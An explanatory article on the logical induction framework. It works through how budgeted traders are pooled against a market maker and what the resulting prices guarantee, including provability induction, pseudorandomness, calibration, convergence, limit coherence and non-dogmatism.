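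the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, today's loss / money left).

If the trader can afford the loss in every plausible world, this factor is 1 and the order doesn't change. In IssaRice's example, you have $10 and are about to make a bet that will lose $30 if Alice is right or $50 if Bob is right. You don't know which of them is right, so you reduce the bet to 10/50 of its size. You then lose $6 if Alice is right or $10 if Bob is right.

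Budgeter has to do this before today's prices are set, so it expresses today's loss as a formula in those prices. The shrunken order is also a formula, built only from operations that trading strategies may contain, including the safe form of division. It is still continuous, so MarketMaker can set prices against it.

Budgeter also has a stricter rule. If a trader's original orders would have used up its budget in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its orders from the next day on. IssaRice wonders whether this rule ever applies. It does, because Budgeter shrinks an order only if the full order would have overdrawn the budget, so every shrunk order triggers the rule.

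This can eliminate good traders too. The trader in the earlier example buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, but the sentence isn't listed as a theorem until day 20. With a budget of $9, the trader runs out of money on day 18, because its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. Its 18 shares later earn it $9 in profit, but it can't buy any more. With a budget of $10, it is down $9.50 on day 19 and can keep trading. From then on Budgeter doesn't interfere, and the profit grows without limit.

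A trader who exploits a market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough that Budgeter never changes the trader's orders. With that budget, the trader still exploits the market.

### Pooling all the traders

No one can know in advance which traders are good or how large a budget each needs, so TradingFirm combines every efficiently computable trader with every whole-dollar budget.

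TradingFirm first needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. It can't build this list by testing each program, because no program can decide in general whether another runs in polynomial time. Instead, it pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial gives for n. If the program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, that pair makes no trade that day. Every pair is therefore an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader appears on the list.

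The kth trader joins the pool on day k. Its copy with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and TradingFirm multiplies that copy's orders by the weight. Trader 1's copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/4, and its copy with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/8. Trader 2's copy with a $1 budget also has a weight of 1/8. The weights of all the copies add up to 1.

On any day the pool contains finitely many traders but infinitely many copies of each. TradingFirm can still calculate their combined order. For each trader, it computes an upper limit on how much the trader could have lost so far, whatever the prices were. The trader's copies with budgets above that limit all place the same order, so TradingFirm adds up their weights and treats them as one copy.

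The weights never change, but a trader loses influence as its copies run out of money. Suppose trader 1 buys a share of "1 + 1 = 3" every day and the price stays at $1. On day 1 its copies have a combined weight of 1/2. On day n only copies with a budget of at least n dollars can still buy, and their combined weight is 1/2ⁿ. By day 10 this is less than a thousandth, so trader 1's purchases do little to offset the sales of a trader that bets against the false sentence. A trader that has made a profit can place larger orders without exceeding its budget.

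### Why nobody exploits the market

The full algorithm alternates between TradingFirm and MarketMaker. Each day, TradingFirm uses past prices to write the pool's order as a formula, and MarketMaker uses the formula to set that day's prices. The next day, TradingFirm starts again with one more day of prices and one more trader.

Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader, the kth on the list, exploited the resulting market. It joins the pool on day k, so the pool leaves out its first k − 1 trades, but these change its worth by only a finite amount. With a large enough budget of b dollars, its copy in the pool also exploits the market. Let X be this copy's worth on some day in some plausible world. X can be made as large as you like by choosing the day and the world.

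The other copies can reduce the pool's worth, but only by a limited amount. A copy with a budget of c dollars loses at most c dollars, multiplied by its weight. If all of them lost everything, the total would be less than

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

The first bracket adds up the weights for the places on the list, and the second adds up the budgets multiplied by their weights. So the pool's worth is at least

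X / 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2.

Since X has no upper limit, neither does the pool's worth. But MarketMaker keeps that worth below one dollar in every world, which is a contradiction. So no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and the market is a logical inductor.

The same inequality limits how much a trader can win. Because the pool is worth less than $1, X must be less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $10, this limit is about $3.1 million. The criterion only requires the limit to be finite, but a reasoner could make many bad predictions before a trader reached it.

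The pool itself doesn't need to run in polynomial time, since MarketMaker can set prices against any order given as a continuous formula. The list of traders is the only part of the proof that depends on polynomial time.

### A toy market day

Suppose the pool consists of just two traders. A has a weight of 2/3 and B has a weight of 1/3, and both can afford their orders. With p as the price of φ and q as the price of ψ, they submit these formulas:

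| Sentence | A's order | B's order | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.8 − p | 0.4 − p | 2/3 |
| ψ | none | 0.3 − q | 0.3 |
| χ (any other sentence) | none | none | not listed |

The pool's order for φ is

2/3 × (0.8 − p) + 1/3 × (0.4 − p) = 2/3 − p,

which is 0 at a price of 2/3, or about 67 cents. After weighting, A buys about 0.09 shares and B sells the same number, so the pool as a whole holds nothing and gains nothing. Neither trader would have chosen this price alone.

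The price of φ is an average of 80 and 40 cents, weighted by how strongly each trader responds to prices. If B ordered 3 × (0.4 − p) shares, the price would fall to 56 cents.

Only B trades ψ, so MarketMaker has to make B's order 0 by setting the price at 30 cents. B's weight doesn't affect this exact price, but it matters for a while in the actual algorithm because MarketMaker ignores gains within its allowance. If B's weight were one in a million, the pool would gain less than a millionth of a dollar even at the worst possible price of ψ, so MarketMaker could give ψ any price up to day 20. After that, the allowance becomes too small, and B's order begins to limit the prices MarketMaker can set.

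Nobody trades χ, so MarketMaker can leave it unlisted until a trader in the pool asks for the free shares.

### How specialists add up to beliefs

We can now add a trader C that uses only the rule that a sentence and its negation should together cost a dollar. If r is the price of "not φ", C orders 1 − p − r shares of both φ and "not φ". Nobody else trades "not φ", so MarketMaker has to set p + r = 1. C's orders are then zero, so the price of φ stays at 2/3 and the price of "not φ" is 1/3. Without C, "not φ" would not be on the list, so C adds a correct belief even though its strategy includes no estimate of whether φ is true.

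Garrabrant and colleagues consider this division of labor one of the main ideas of the framework. They contrast it with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method for predicting data that averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. Each of those hypotheses has to predict the data, whereas a trader only has to find a mistake in the current prices and can ignore every sentence outside its specialty. Garrabrant and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock with a similar use of prediction markets to learn to bet on events, and extend the idea to every sentence of a formal language.

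The traders don't need to know what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine numbering the basic sentences of arithmetic, so that the algorithm receives only facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The algorithm still learns arithmetic, because traders who spot patterns among the numbers survive, while those who bet against the patterns run out of money.

If B loses all its money on φ, it can no longer trade in ψ, even if it was right about ψ. The toy market has no other trader in ψ, but the full list includes one that copies B's trades in ψ and never trades in φ. This trader has its own budget, so B's losses on φ don't affect it. However, it may come much later on the list than B, in which case it starts with a much smaller weight.

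The finished belief state doesn't show where a price came from. On the toy day, φ has a price because two traders disagreed, and "not φ" has one because C compared two prices. The price of ψ reflects the opinion of one trader, whom no other trader opposed.

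## What does it learn before the answers can be checked?

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can easily be right about every theorem eventually, by giving each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. Being right before finding the proof is harder, and a logical inductor does this for large classes of sentences.

The guarantees cover the price of the nth sentence on day n, for endless lists φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out in polynomial time. If you arrange the rows of the reasoner's spreadsheet in the order of the list, these prices lie on its diagonal. In exact terms, a market gives the sentences the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … in a timely manner if, for every margin ε, however small, there is a day N after which

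|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε.

The definition puts no limit on how late N may be.

### Theorems that are easy to write and hard to prove

Suppose every sentence on the list is a theorem, but the proofs quickly get longer. The deductive process proves the first sentence on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100, and the nth on day 10ⁿ⁻¹. You might expect the reasoner's confidence to fall behind in the same way. *Provability induction* is the theorem that it doesn't. For every list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time,

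Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

If the theory disproves every sentence on the list, the prices tend to 0 instead.

To see why, suppose the nth theorem costs less than 90 cents on day n, and that this happens on infinitely many days. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share, and holds it until the proof arrives. The share is then worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least 10 cents. It then repeats this with the next theorem priced below 90 cents. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any fixed price below a dollar.

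The trader must wait for each proof before it buys again. If it bought a share every day at 90 cents, it would have spent $90 by day 100, when only three of its sentences have proofs. In a plausible world where the other 97 are false, it would be down $87. By day 1,000 it could be down $896. Because these possible losses have no limit, a trader that buys every day doesn't exploit the market.

The patient trader is extremely slow. If it buys the seventh theorem on day 7, it has to wait until day 1,000,000 for the proof. If it then buys another the next day, that proof arrives on day 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The criterion sets no deadline for profits, so even this trader is enough to prove the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make their proof easy and a clever one would profit faster. Because the argument allows such long waits, it doesn't show whether the price is right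 on day 1,000.

The trader must smooth its orders as usual and also check whether the process has settled its earlier purchases. This check can take longer than polynomial time, so on day n the trader runs each check for at most n steps and treats a sentence as open until a check finishes. It may detect a proof late, but this only delays the next purchase.

### A program that outputs 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the theory can't prove that it always does. The program takes longer to run as the input grows. For any single input n, the theory can prove the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", because running the program to the end amounts to a proof. But no finite number of runs proves this for all inputs.

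Writing the sentence for input n takes almost no time, since it only needs the program's description and n. A program can therefore write out this list of theorems quickly, so provability induction applies. For large n, the reasoner is nearly certain by day n that the output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the run will take a billion years.

The general statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" is not a theorem, so provability induction doesn't apply to it. The reasoner comes to expect each new case to fit the pattern without having to be certain of the rule. Provability induction also doesn't determine which of the three numbers the program will output, although the prices of the three possibilities must add up to about a dollar.

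Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan was famous for producing results without rigorous proofs. In the analogy, Hardy checks these results one by one, and after enough of them have held up, he begins to trust the later ones too, including those whose proofs are far beyond him. The list of theorems corresponds to Ramanujan, the slow deductive process to Hardy's checking, and the market prices to Hardy's beliefs.

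### Why checking on day n is enough

Provability induction also holds if we check two sentences a day instead of one. If a program can write out the whole list of theorems in polynomial time, it can also write out every second one. Provability induction then applies to the list φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, …, so the price of φ₂ₙ on day n also tends to 1. The same is true of the odd-numbered sentences, so the reasoner eventually learns at least two new theorems a day.

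The list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, … also works, and its 1,000th entry is the millionth sentence of the original list. Any polynomial speed-up is possible this way, though each list has its own day after which the prices are reliable. Some lists allow a much larger speed-up. The sentence about the program's output on input 2ⁿ is short, so the reasoner also becomes nearly certain of it by day n.

The price might also be right on day n and wrong the next day. *Persistence of knowledge* rules this out for many lists. The price of each sentence eventually settles at some value. Suppose these final values get ever closer to a sequence of probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … that a program can compute in polynomial time. Then the largest error from day n onwards also shrinks to nothing:

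max over all days m ≥ n of |Pₘ(φₙ) − pₙ| → 0 as n grows.

(Strictly, this is the least upper bound of the errors, since there may be no largest one.) For a list of theorems, each pₙ is 1. When n is large, the price of the nth theorem is therefore close to a dollar on day n and never falls far below that again. If prices kept dropping and recovering, a trader could check the first n sentences on each day n, buy any that had become too cheap, and sell them when their prices recovered.

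*Preemptive learning* covers lists for which no fast program can compute the final values. Suppose that you start watching φₙ on day n and write down the highest price it ever reaches from then on. If this highest price is at least 70 cents for every large n, then the price on day n is already at least about 70 cents. In symbols,

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (highest price of φₙ from day n on).

The lim inf of a sequence is the lowest value that it keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. A matching statement holds for the lowest price that each φₙ reaches. If the price of every φₙ falls to 30 cents or less at some point, the price of φₙ on day n is at most about 30 cents.

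A trader could otherwise buy φₙ on day n at 60 cents and sell it later at 70. After the sale it owns no shares, so it keeps its 10 cents whether φₙ is true or false. But a trader can profit on every sale and still risk larger and larger losses. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that spends $1 every day and sells each purchase for $2, but has to wait until day 4n to sell what it bought on day n. By day 400 it has spent $400 and sold only its first 100 purchases, for $200, so it could lose $200, and this possible loss keeps growing. The trader in the proof avoids this by making new purchases smaller while too much of its money is tied up in old ones.

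### Digits that no fast method predicts

Some lists mix true and false sentences, with no quick way to tell which are which. One example is the list whose nth sentence is "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In its usual form, Ack(1, 1) is 3, Ack(2, 2) is 7, Ack(3, 3) is 61, and Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3, which is far too large to write out.

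Each sentence is short, and the theory can eventually prove or disprove it, so its price ends at $1 or $0. But a trader on day n has no known way to work out which. Provability induction doesn't apply, because the list contains both theorems and disprovable sentences. By preemptive learning, if the price of each sentence will be 10 cents at some point after day n, it is already close to 10 cents on day n. However, this doesn't explain why the price should ever be 10 cents.

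The explanation requires a definition of randomness. The digits of π are fully determined and look random only to a reasoner who doesn't have time to compute them, so Garrabrant and colleagues define randomness relative to a market. Their definition uses ways of singling out some of the sentences. A *weighting* gives each sentence φₙ a weight wₙ from 0 to 1, and the weights must add up to infinity, so that the weighting never stops picking out sentences. Each weight wₙ may depend on the market's prices up to day n, through the same continuous formulas that traders use, and a program must be able to write down each formula in polynomial time.

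Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is a theorem and 0 if the theory disproves it. The list is *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to the market, if

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p

for every weighting of this kind. One weighting counts all the sentences equally, so a fraction p of the whole list must be true. Another counts only every second sentence. A third counts sentences that cost more than 10 cents. If these were true more often than the rest, the prices would contain some information about the digits, and the list would not be pseudorandom relative to that market. The definition has to include prices because the market may spend more time on its calculations than any trader can.

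The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p if the list is pseudorandom with frequency p. For the Ackermann digits, p is 10%. Suppose the market instead kept returning to prices of 8 cents or less. A trader could buy at those prices while never holding more than one share in total of sentences it has not yet seen settled. The sizes of its purchases form a weighting of the permitted kind, so about 10% of what it buys must turn out to be true. After buying 1,000 shares, it has paid at most $80, and about 100 of the shares are worth a dollar each. It has gained about $20, with at most another dollar at stake in open sentences. It may lose money at first, but its losses are bounded because the frequency tends to 10%. If the market kept returning to prices of 12 cents or more, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

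Provability induction is a special case of this result. If every sentence on a list is a theorem, the frequency of true sentences is 100% under every weighting, and the price tends to a dollar. An intermediate case is a less reliable Ramanujan who is wrong about one claim in ten. If no fast method can identify the wrong claims in advance, the price of his nth claim on day n tends to 90 cents.

The 10% price depends on the assumption that the Ackermann digits are unpredictable. This is very plausible, but mathematicians have not even proved that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s.

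Earlier repairs to probability theory allowed a reasoner to be 99% sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9. The logical induction criterion also allows this if it happens only once. But suppose that on every day n the reasoner is 99% sure that the 10ⁿth digit is a 9. Known methods need far more than polynomial time in n to compute that digit. If the digits are pseudorandom relative to the market, a trader can exploit the market by selling these sentences at 99 cents and paying out on only one in ten. The criterion therefore constrains a reasoner's beliefs about digits it hasn't computed, but only in the long run and only for digits in such a sequence.

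### When is a price of 80 cents right?

A reasoner that notices real patterns might also see patterns that don't exist. The usual test for this is *calibration*: of the claims the reasoner gives a probability of about 80%, about 80% should turn out to be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version that they call *recurring calibration*. Take a list of sentences that the theory can all settle, and look only at the sentences whose price on day n is between, say, 79 and 81 cents. Assume there are infinitely many of these. As you go down the list, keep a running count of the fraction that are true. If this fraction settles at some value, the value is between 79% and 81%. If it never settles, it still keeps coming back to that range, or arbitrarily close to it. (The exact theorem counts prices near the ends of the range only in part, to avoid a jump.)

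Calibration is a weak standard because a reasoner can meet it by deliberately making bad forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has given 80% to 100 claims, of which only 70 were true. The forecaster then gives 80% to another 50 claims that it knows are true. Now 120 of the 150 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, but the forecaster could have given the last 50 claims 100%.

*Recurring unbiasedness* is a stronger guarantee that makes this kind of cheating detectable. It uses the weightings from the definition of pseudorandomness to measure the average difference between price and truth:

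[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This average either settles at 0 or keeps returning arbitrarily close to it. Suppose the market charges 80 cents for every sentence on a list where all the even-numbered sentences and 60% of the odd-numbered ones are true. The prices are perfectly calibrated overall, but a weighting that counts only the even-numbered sentences shows that they are 20 cents too cheap, so no logical inductor can keep these prices. A lasting bias could go undetected only if no fast formula, even one with access to the prices, could separate the overpriced sentences from the underpriced ones.

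### Clusters that share one answer

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences for which the average never settles. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth cluster are true if the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even and false if it is odd.

A reasoner who can't compute these digits in time should give each sentence a probability of about 50%. Suppose the billion sentences in the tenth cluster are all true. The first nine clusters contain only about 111 million sentences in total, so at the end of the tenth, more than 90% of all the sentences so far are true. If the eleventh cluster is false, it adds ten billion false sentences, and the fraction of true ones drops below 10%. If the reasoner gave every sentence a probability of 50%, its probabilities were too low by at least 40 percentage points on average at the end of the tenth cluster,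 and too high by at least 40 points at the end of the eleventh.

The swings never die out, because each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together. The reasoner looks well calibrated only around the days when the fraction of true sentences passes 50%, and recurring calibration guarantees nothing more for such a list. Yet 50% was the right probability every time. Calibration looks terrible for long stretches only because the same unknown digit is counted a billion times.

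Garrabrant and colleagues argue that judging each probability in light of the earlier answers doesn't do much to correct for the repetition, because one usually needs the probability of the sentence itself, whatever the earlier answers turn out to be. To calculate that, the reasoner would have to combine a separate probability for each possible set of earlier answers. For the 21st sentence on a list, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or more than a million, and even tiny errors in so many probabilities could make the result useless.

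The pseudorandomness theorem as stated above doesn't cover the clusters either, since the frequency of true sentences has no limit. A stronger version allows only *patient* weightings, meaning that the total weight they give to the sentences from day n to some later day f(n) stays below a fixed number. For the clusters, f(n) = 10n is late enough, because day 10n falls after the end of any cluster that begins on day n. This limits the total weight of each cluster, so the cluster of a billion sentences can't outweigh all the earlier ones. If the digits are unpredictable, half of the weight falls on true sentences in the long run, and by the theorem the price on day n tends to 50 cents.

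This restriction matches the limit on a trader, which can't stake more on a cluster than it can afford to lose, however many sentences the cluster contains. The stronger theorem also allows the right probability to vary from sentence to sentence. On a list where 30% of the odd-numbered sentences and 70% of the even-numbered ones are true, with no further pattern, the prices eventually alternate between about 30 and 70 cents.

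### What feedback adds

A reasoner that learns how one guess turned out before making the next can correct a bias as it develops. In the clusters, it may have to make a billion guesses before it learns anything about the first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that feedback restores unbiasedness. If a weighting counts only sentences so far apart that a program can work out the answer to each before the next is due, the average difference between price and truth tends to 0, whereas without feedback it may only return to 0 from time to time.

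The gaps may have to be very large. Suppose it takes about 2ᵐ steps to settle the mth sentence. You could count the reasoner's guess on day 3, then wait until day 8, when 2³ steps have passed and the third sentence can be settled. The next guesses to count would be on days 256 and 2²⁵⁶. The guarantee covers the guesses on these days but not the ones in between. Shorter gaps would be enough if a program could settle the mth sentence in time polynomial in m, but then the theorem would be pointless, because a trader could compute the answer on day m and the price would have to approach 0 or 1.

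Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the prices may be pure guesswork for lists without such feedback, where the frequency of true sentences never settles and no fast method can predict the jumps. The clusters are an exception only because their frequency of true sentences is still stable under patient weightings.

### The nth binary digit of π

Once n is large enough, a logical inductor must, by day n, assign the sentence "the nth binary digit of π is a 1" a probability close to 1 if it is true and close to 0 if it is false. This seems an absurd demand on a reasoner with limited computation, because the digits look random and nobody knows a rule for guessing the hundredth from the previous 99. It might seem more sensible for the reasoner to notice this and answer 50% until it has computed the digit.

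The nth binary digit of π can be computed in polynomial time, since ordinary arithmetic on a standard series for π gives the first n digits in roughly n² steps. On day n, a program can therefore compute the digit and write down whichever sentence is true, "the nth digit is a 1" or "the nth digit is a 0". These sentences form a list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, so by provability induction, the price a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n tends to a dollar as n grows. The inductor doesn't have to guess the digit from earlier ones, because by day n some trader has had time to calculate it.

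The same trick fails for the Ackermann digits. A program can quickly write "the Ack(n, n)th digit is a 7", but it has no known way to find out in time whether to write this sentence or its negation. These digits are just as computable in principle, but the inductor is allowed to assign this sentence a probability of 10%. So the criterion doesn't require correct prices for every computable sequence. It separates digits that a trader has time to compute by day n from digits that the trader must treat as random, and for the second group the inductor gives the same answer as the sensible reasoner.

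The binary digits of π do have a pattern, in the sense that a few lines of code produce all of them, much as a one-line rule produces the decimal digits of 1/3, which are all 3s. But the code for π takes longer to run. Protecting the reasoner only against traders with short programs wouldn't help, because a trader that computes π also has a short program.

The objection is partly right, because a reasoner that has to keep up with every procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n is not very bounded. But Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2017 that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". They explain that the method would work in the same way with only linear-time traders, whose time on day n is at most a fixed multiple of n. If the limit is so tight that no trader can compute the nth digit of π by day n, no trader can exploit the market just by knowing the digit, and the reasoner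 is free to answer 50%.

With a narrower class of traders, the reasoner also loses some of its guarantees. For example, the proof about pseudorandom lists uses a trader that profits from wrong prices. That trader needs about n² steps just to check which of its sentences are still open, so the proof doesn't carry over unchanged. The speed-up from the nth theorem to the n²th also relies on the generous limit. And if the limit is tight enough that the reasoner doesn't have to compute π, it also doesn't have to learn any other pattern that takes as long to find, including patterns that would be worth finding for a reasoner that computes for longer.

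## How consistent are its beliefs on one day and in the limit?

On any given day, a logical inductor's beliefs can be badly inconsistent. A sentence and its negation are both priced at 0 if neither is on the day's list, and the prices of listed sentences can also be inconsistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that takes more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for two particular sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, even though ψ is true in every plausible world where "φ and ψ" is true.

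### A ruined day

The criterion allows much greater inconsistency on a single day, because a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days. This property is called *closure under finite perturbations*. For example, you can set every price on day 23 to 0, and each trader gains only a finite amount from that day's free shares.

The ruined prices don't let a trader exploit the market, even though its formulas for day 24 and beyond may refer to them. Suppose a trader did exploit the ruined market. A copy could skip day 23 and put a 0 in its later formulas wherever the original uses a price from that day. On every other day, the copy would then place the same orders in the undamaged market as the original places in the ruined one. The two traders' worth would differ only by the trade on day 23, so the copy would exploit the undamaged market, which is impossible because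 that market is a logical inductor.

The same argument applies to the first billion days, so the criterion guarantees properties only in the limit or on every day after some unknown day.

### Why prices settle

Suppose the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. After 100 swings, the trader would have at least $20 in cash and own no shares, so it would keep the money whether or not the conjecture is true. This trader would exploit the market. The same argument applies to any other pair of prices, so in a logical inductor the price of every sentence must converge. P∞(φ) is the limiting price of φ.

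The trader in the full proof adjusts its orders smoothly and limits its risk by never owning more than one share. In the Goldbach example, it starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and owns a whole share by the time the price reaches 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and has sold everything by the time the price reaches 60. Every complete cycle gains at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 45 cents at risk.

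The trader doesn't look at the list of theorems, so prices settle regardless of the order in which theorems arrive, as long as the theory is consistent. Some other ways of learning from proofs don't have this property. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an essay on reasoners that update on proved implications, points out that learning "A implies B" tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, and so do many other sentences that seem unrelated to A and to each other. Learning that A implies one of them rules out the case where A is true and the other sentence is false, which lowers A to 1/3. A second such implication lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to 1/1,025. Someone who chooses which implications to prove can therefore push A down, or push it up by proving that other sentences imply it.

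*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a method by Sam Eisenstat that resists such manipulation without a market. It uses Bayesian updating and converges to coherent probabilities. The method starts by drawing sentences at random, one at a time, and rejecting any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

### Why the limit is coherent

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that probabilities for sentences are coherent with a theory if they meet three conditions:

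- every theorem has probability 1,
- every sentence that the theory disproves has probability 0,
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

A logical inductor's limiting prices meet all three. If the price of a theorem settled below a dollar, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share every day, like the trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If the price of a disproved sentence settled above 0, a trader could exploit the market by selling one share every day.

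For the third condition, let c be a new symbol for a number that the axioms don't mention. "c = 0" and "c = 1" can't both be true. Suppose their prices settled at 30 and 40 cents, while "c = 0 or c = 1" settled at 80 cents. A trader could make about 10 cents by selling one share of the combined sentence and buying one share of each of the others. If c is 0 or 1, one of the shares it bought pays a dollar, and it owes a dollar on the share it sold. Otherwise all three shares are worthless. The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader can repeat the trade every day.

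These traders have to start after the relevant theorem has been proved and the prices have almost settled. Nobody needs to know when that is, because for every possible starting day there is a trader with that day written into its program, and one that starts at a suitable time is enough to exploit the market.

The conditions also rule out the clashes from the opening examples. φ and "not φ" can't both be true, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so their limiting prices add up to a dollar. If φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" can't both be true, so

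P∞(φ) + 1 − P∞(ψ) = P∞(φ or not ψ) ≤ 1,

and therefore P∞(φ) ≤ P∞(ψ).

The limit is a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the theory. It has the logical omniscience that classical probability theory requires, but the reasoner doesn't have to reach it on any day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 is also coherent in the limit. They consider logical induction appealing mainly because its beliefs become reasonable much earlier.

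### Seven sentences, three of them true

Consider again the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. By provability induction, the reasoner comes to expect one of these three outputs on input n by day n. A further theorem constrains the separate prices of the three possibilities. Suppose a program can write out k lists of sentences in polynomial time, and for each n the theory proves that exactly one of the k nth entries is true. Then on day n the prices of these k entries add up to nearly a dollar:

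Pₙ(φₙ¹) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) → 1 as n grows.

If the sum of the prices kept rising above $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, wait until exactly one of the sentences was true in every plausible world, so that it owed exactly a dollar, and then start again with a later set. If the sum kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could profit by buying one share of each. A logical inductor therefore can't keep giving two incompatible outputs a probability of 60% each for new inputs forever.

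*Affine coherence* extends this to every relation that you can write as a sum of sentences with coefficients. With 1 for true and 0 for false, φ + ψ − 2 ≥ 0 means that both sentences are true, and ψ − φ ≥ 0 means that φ implies ψ. Like a trade, such a combination has a value in each world and another at the market's prices. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be combinations that a program can write out in polynomial time, with coefficients whose total size stays below some fixed number. Then

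lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ).

A mirror-image statement holds for the highest values. Suppose every consistent world gives Aₙ a value between 2 and 4 when n is large. The limiting prices are an average over those worlds, so they also give Aₙ a value between 2 and 4. If the limiting prices put that value between 2.5 and 3, the prices on day n already give Aₙ a value in roughly the same narrower range.

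Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with sets of seven sentences, of which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. The truth values add up to 3 in every consistent world, so the prices of the nth set on day n must add up to nearly $3. If the reasoner can't tell the sentences apart, it might price each at about 43 cents. If the seven together cost $2.80, a trader could buy one share of each and eventually gain 20 cents without having to judge whether any particular sentence is true.

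The sum also stays close to $3 afterwards, provided n is large enough. Once the reasoner refutes one of the seven sentences, the other six must cost about 50 cents on average. If it then proves another, the remaining five share about $2, an average of 40 cents each. Meanwhile, prices can shift between the sentences. A sentence may rise in price because a likely sentence probably implies it, or fall because it probably implies something unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues describe each day's beliefs as the combined result of many such constraints.

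This is partial prediction within a single belief state. The reasoner is almost certain how many of the seven sentences are true, but it may have no idea which ones.

### Open sentences keep some doubt

If a Bayesian assigns a statement T probability 0, no evidence e can raise it, because P(T and e) / P(e) is also 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken.

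A logical inductor can break this rule on any single day, as the ruined day 23 shows. It can recover because it doesn't compute each day's prices by conditioning the previous day's. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that is completely sure, for a while, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but will eventually correct the mistake.

In the limit, however, the price P∞(φ) lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory neither proves nor disproves φ. This theorem is called *non-dogmatism*. Suppose the price of such a sentence tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total and keep gaining shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world, so it would exploit the market. If the price tended to a dollar instead, a trader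 could sell shares in the same pattern.

This is enough for single sentences but not for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose a reasoner starts from pure logic and treats each ZFC axiom as an independent coin toss. It then gives the first ten axioms a joint probability of 1/1,024 and all of them a joint probability of 0, even though each axiom alone has a probability of 1/2.

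*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. If a program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and they are all consistent with the theory and with each other, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that

P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n.

Let φₙ be the statement that the first n axioms of ZFC are all true. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting prices of all the φₙ stay above some ε > 0, so they give a positive probability to all the axioms holding at once. If there were no such ε, a trader could buy one share of some φₙ that cost less than 50 cents, then one that cost less than 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. All its shares would pay out together in a world where every axiom is true.

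By contrast, Solomonoff induction gives the set of all completions of Peano arithmetic a probability of 0. (A completion is a consistent way to decide every sentence that the axioms leave open.) Garrabrant and colleagues explain that problems can arise if you build a logical reasoner by numbering the sentences, treating their truth values as a string of bits, and conditioning Solomonoff's predictor on a few more axioms each day. The conditional probabilities may become ill-behaved because the probability of the axioms so far shrinks to 0.

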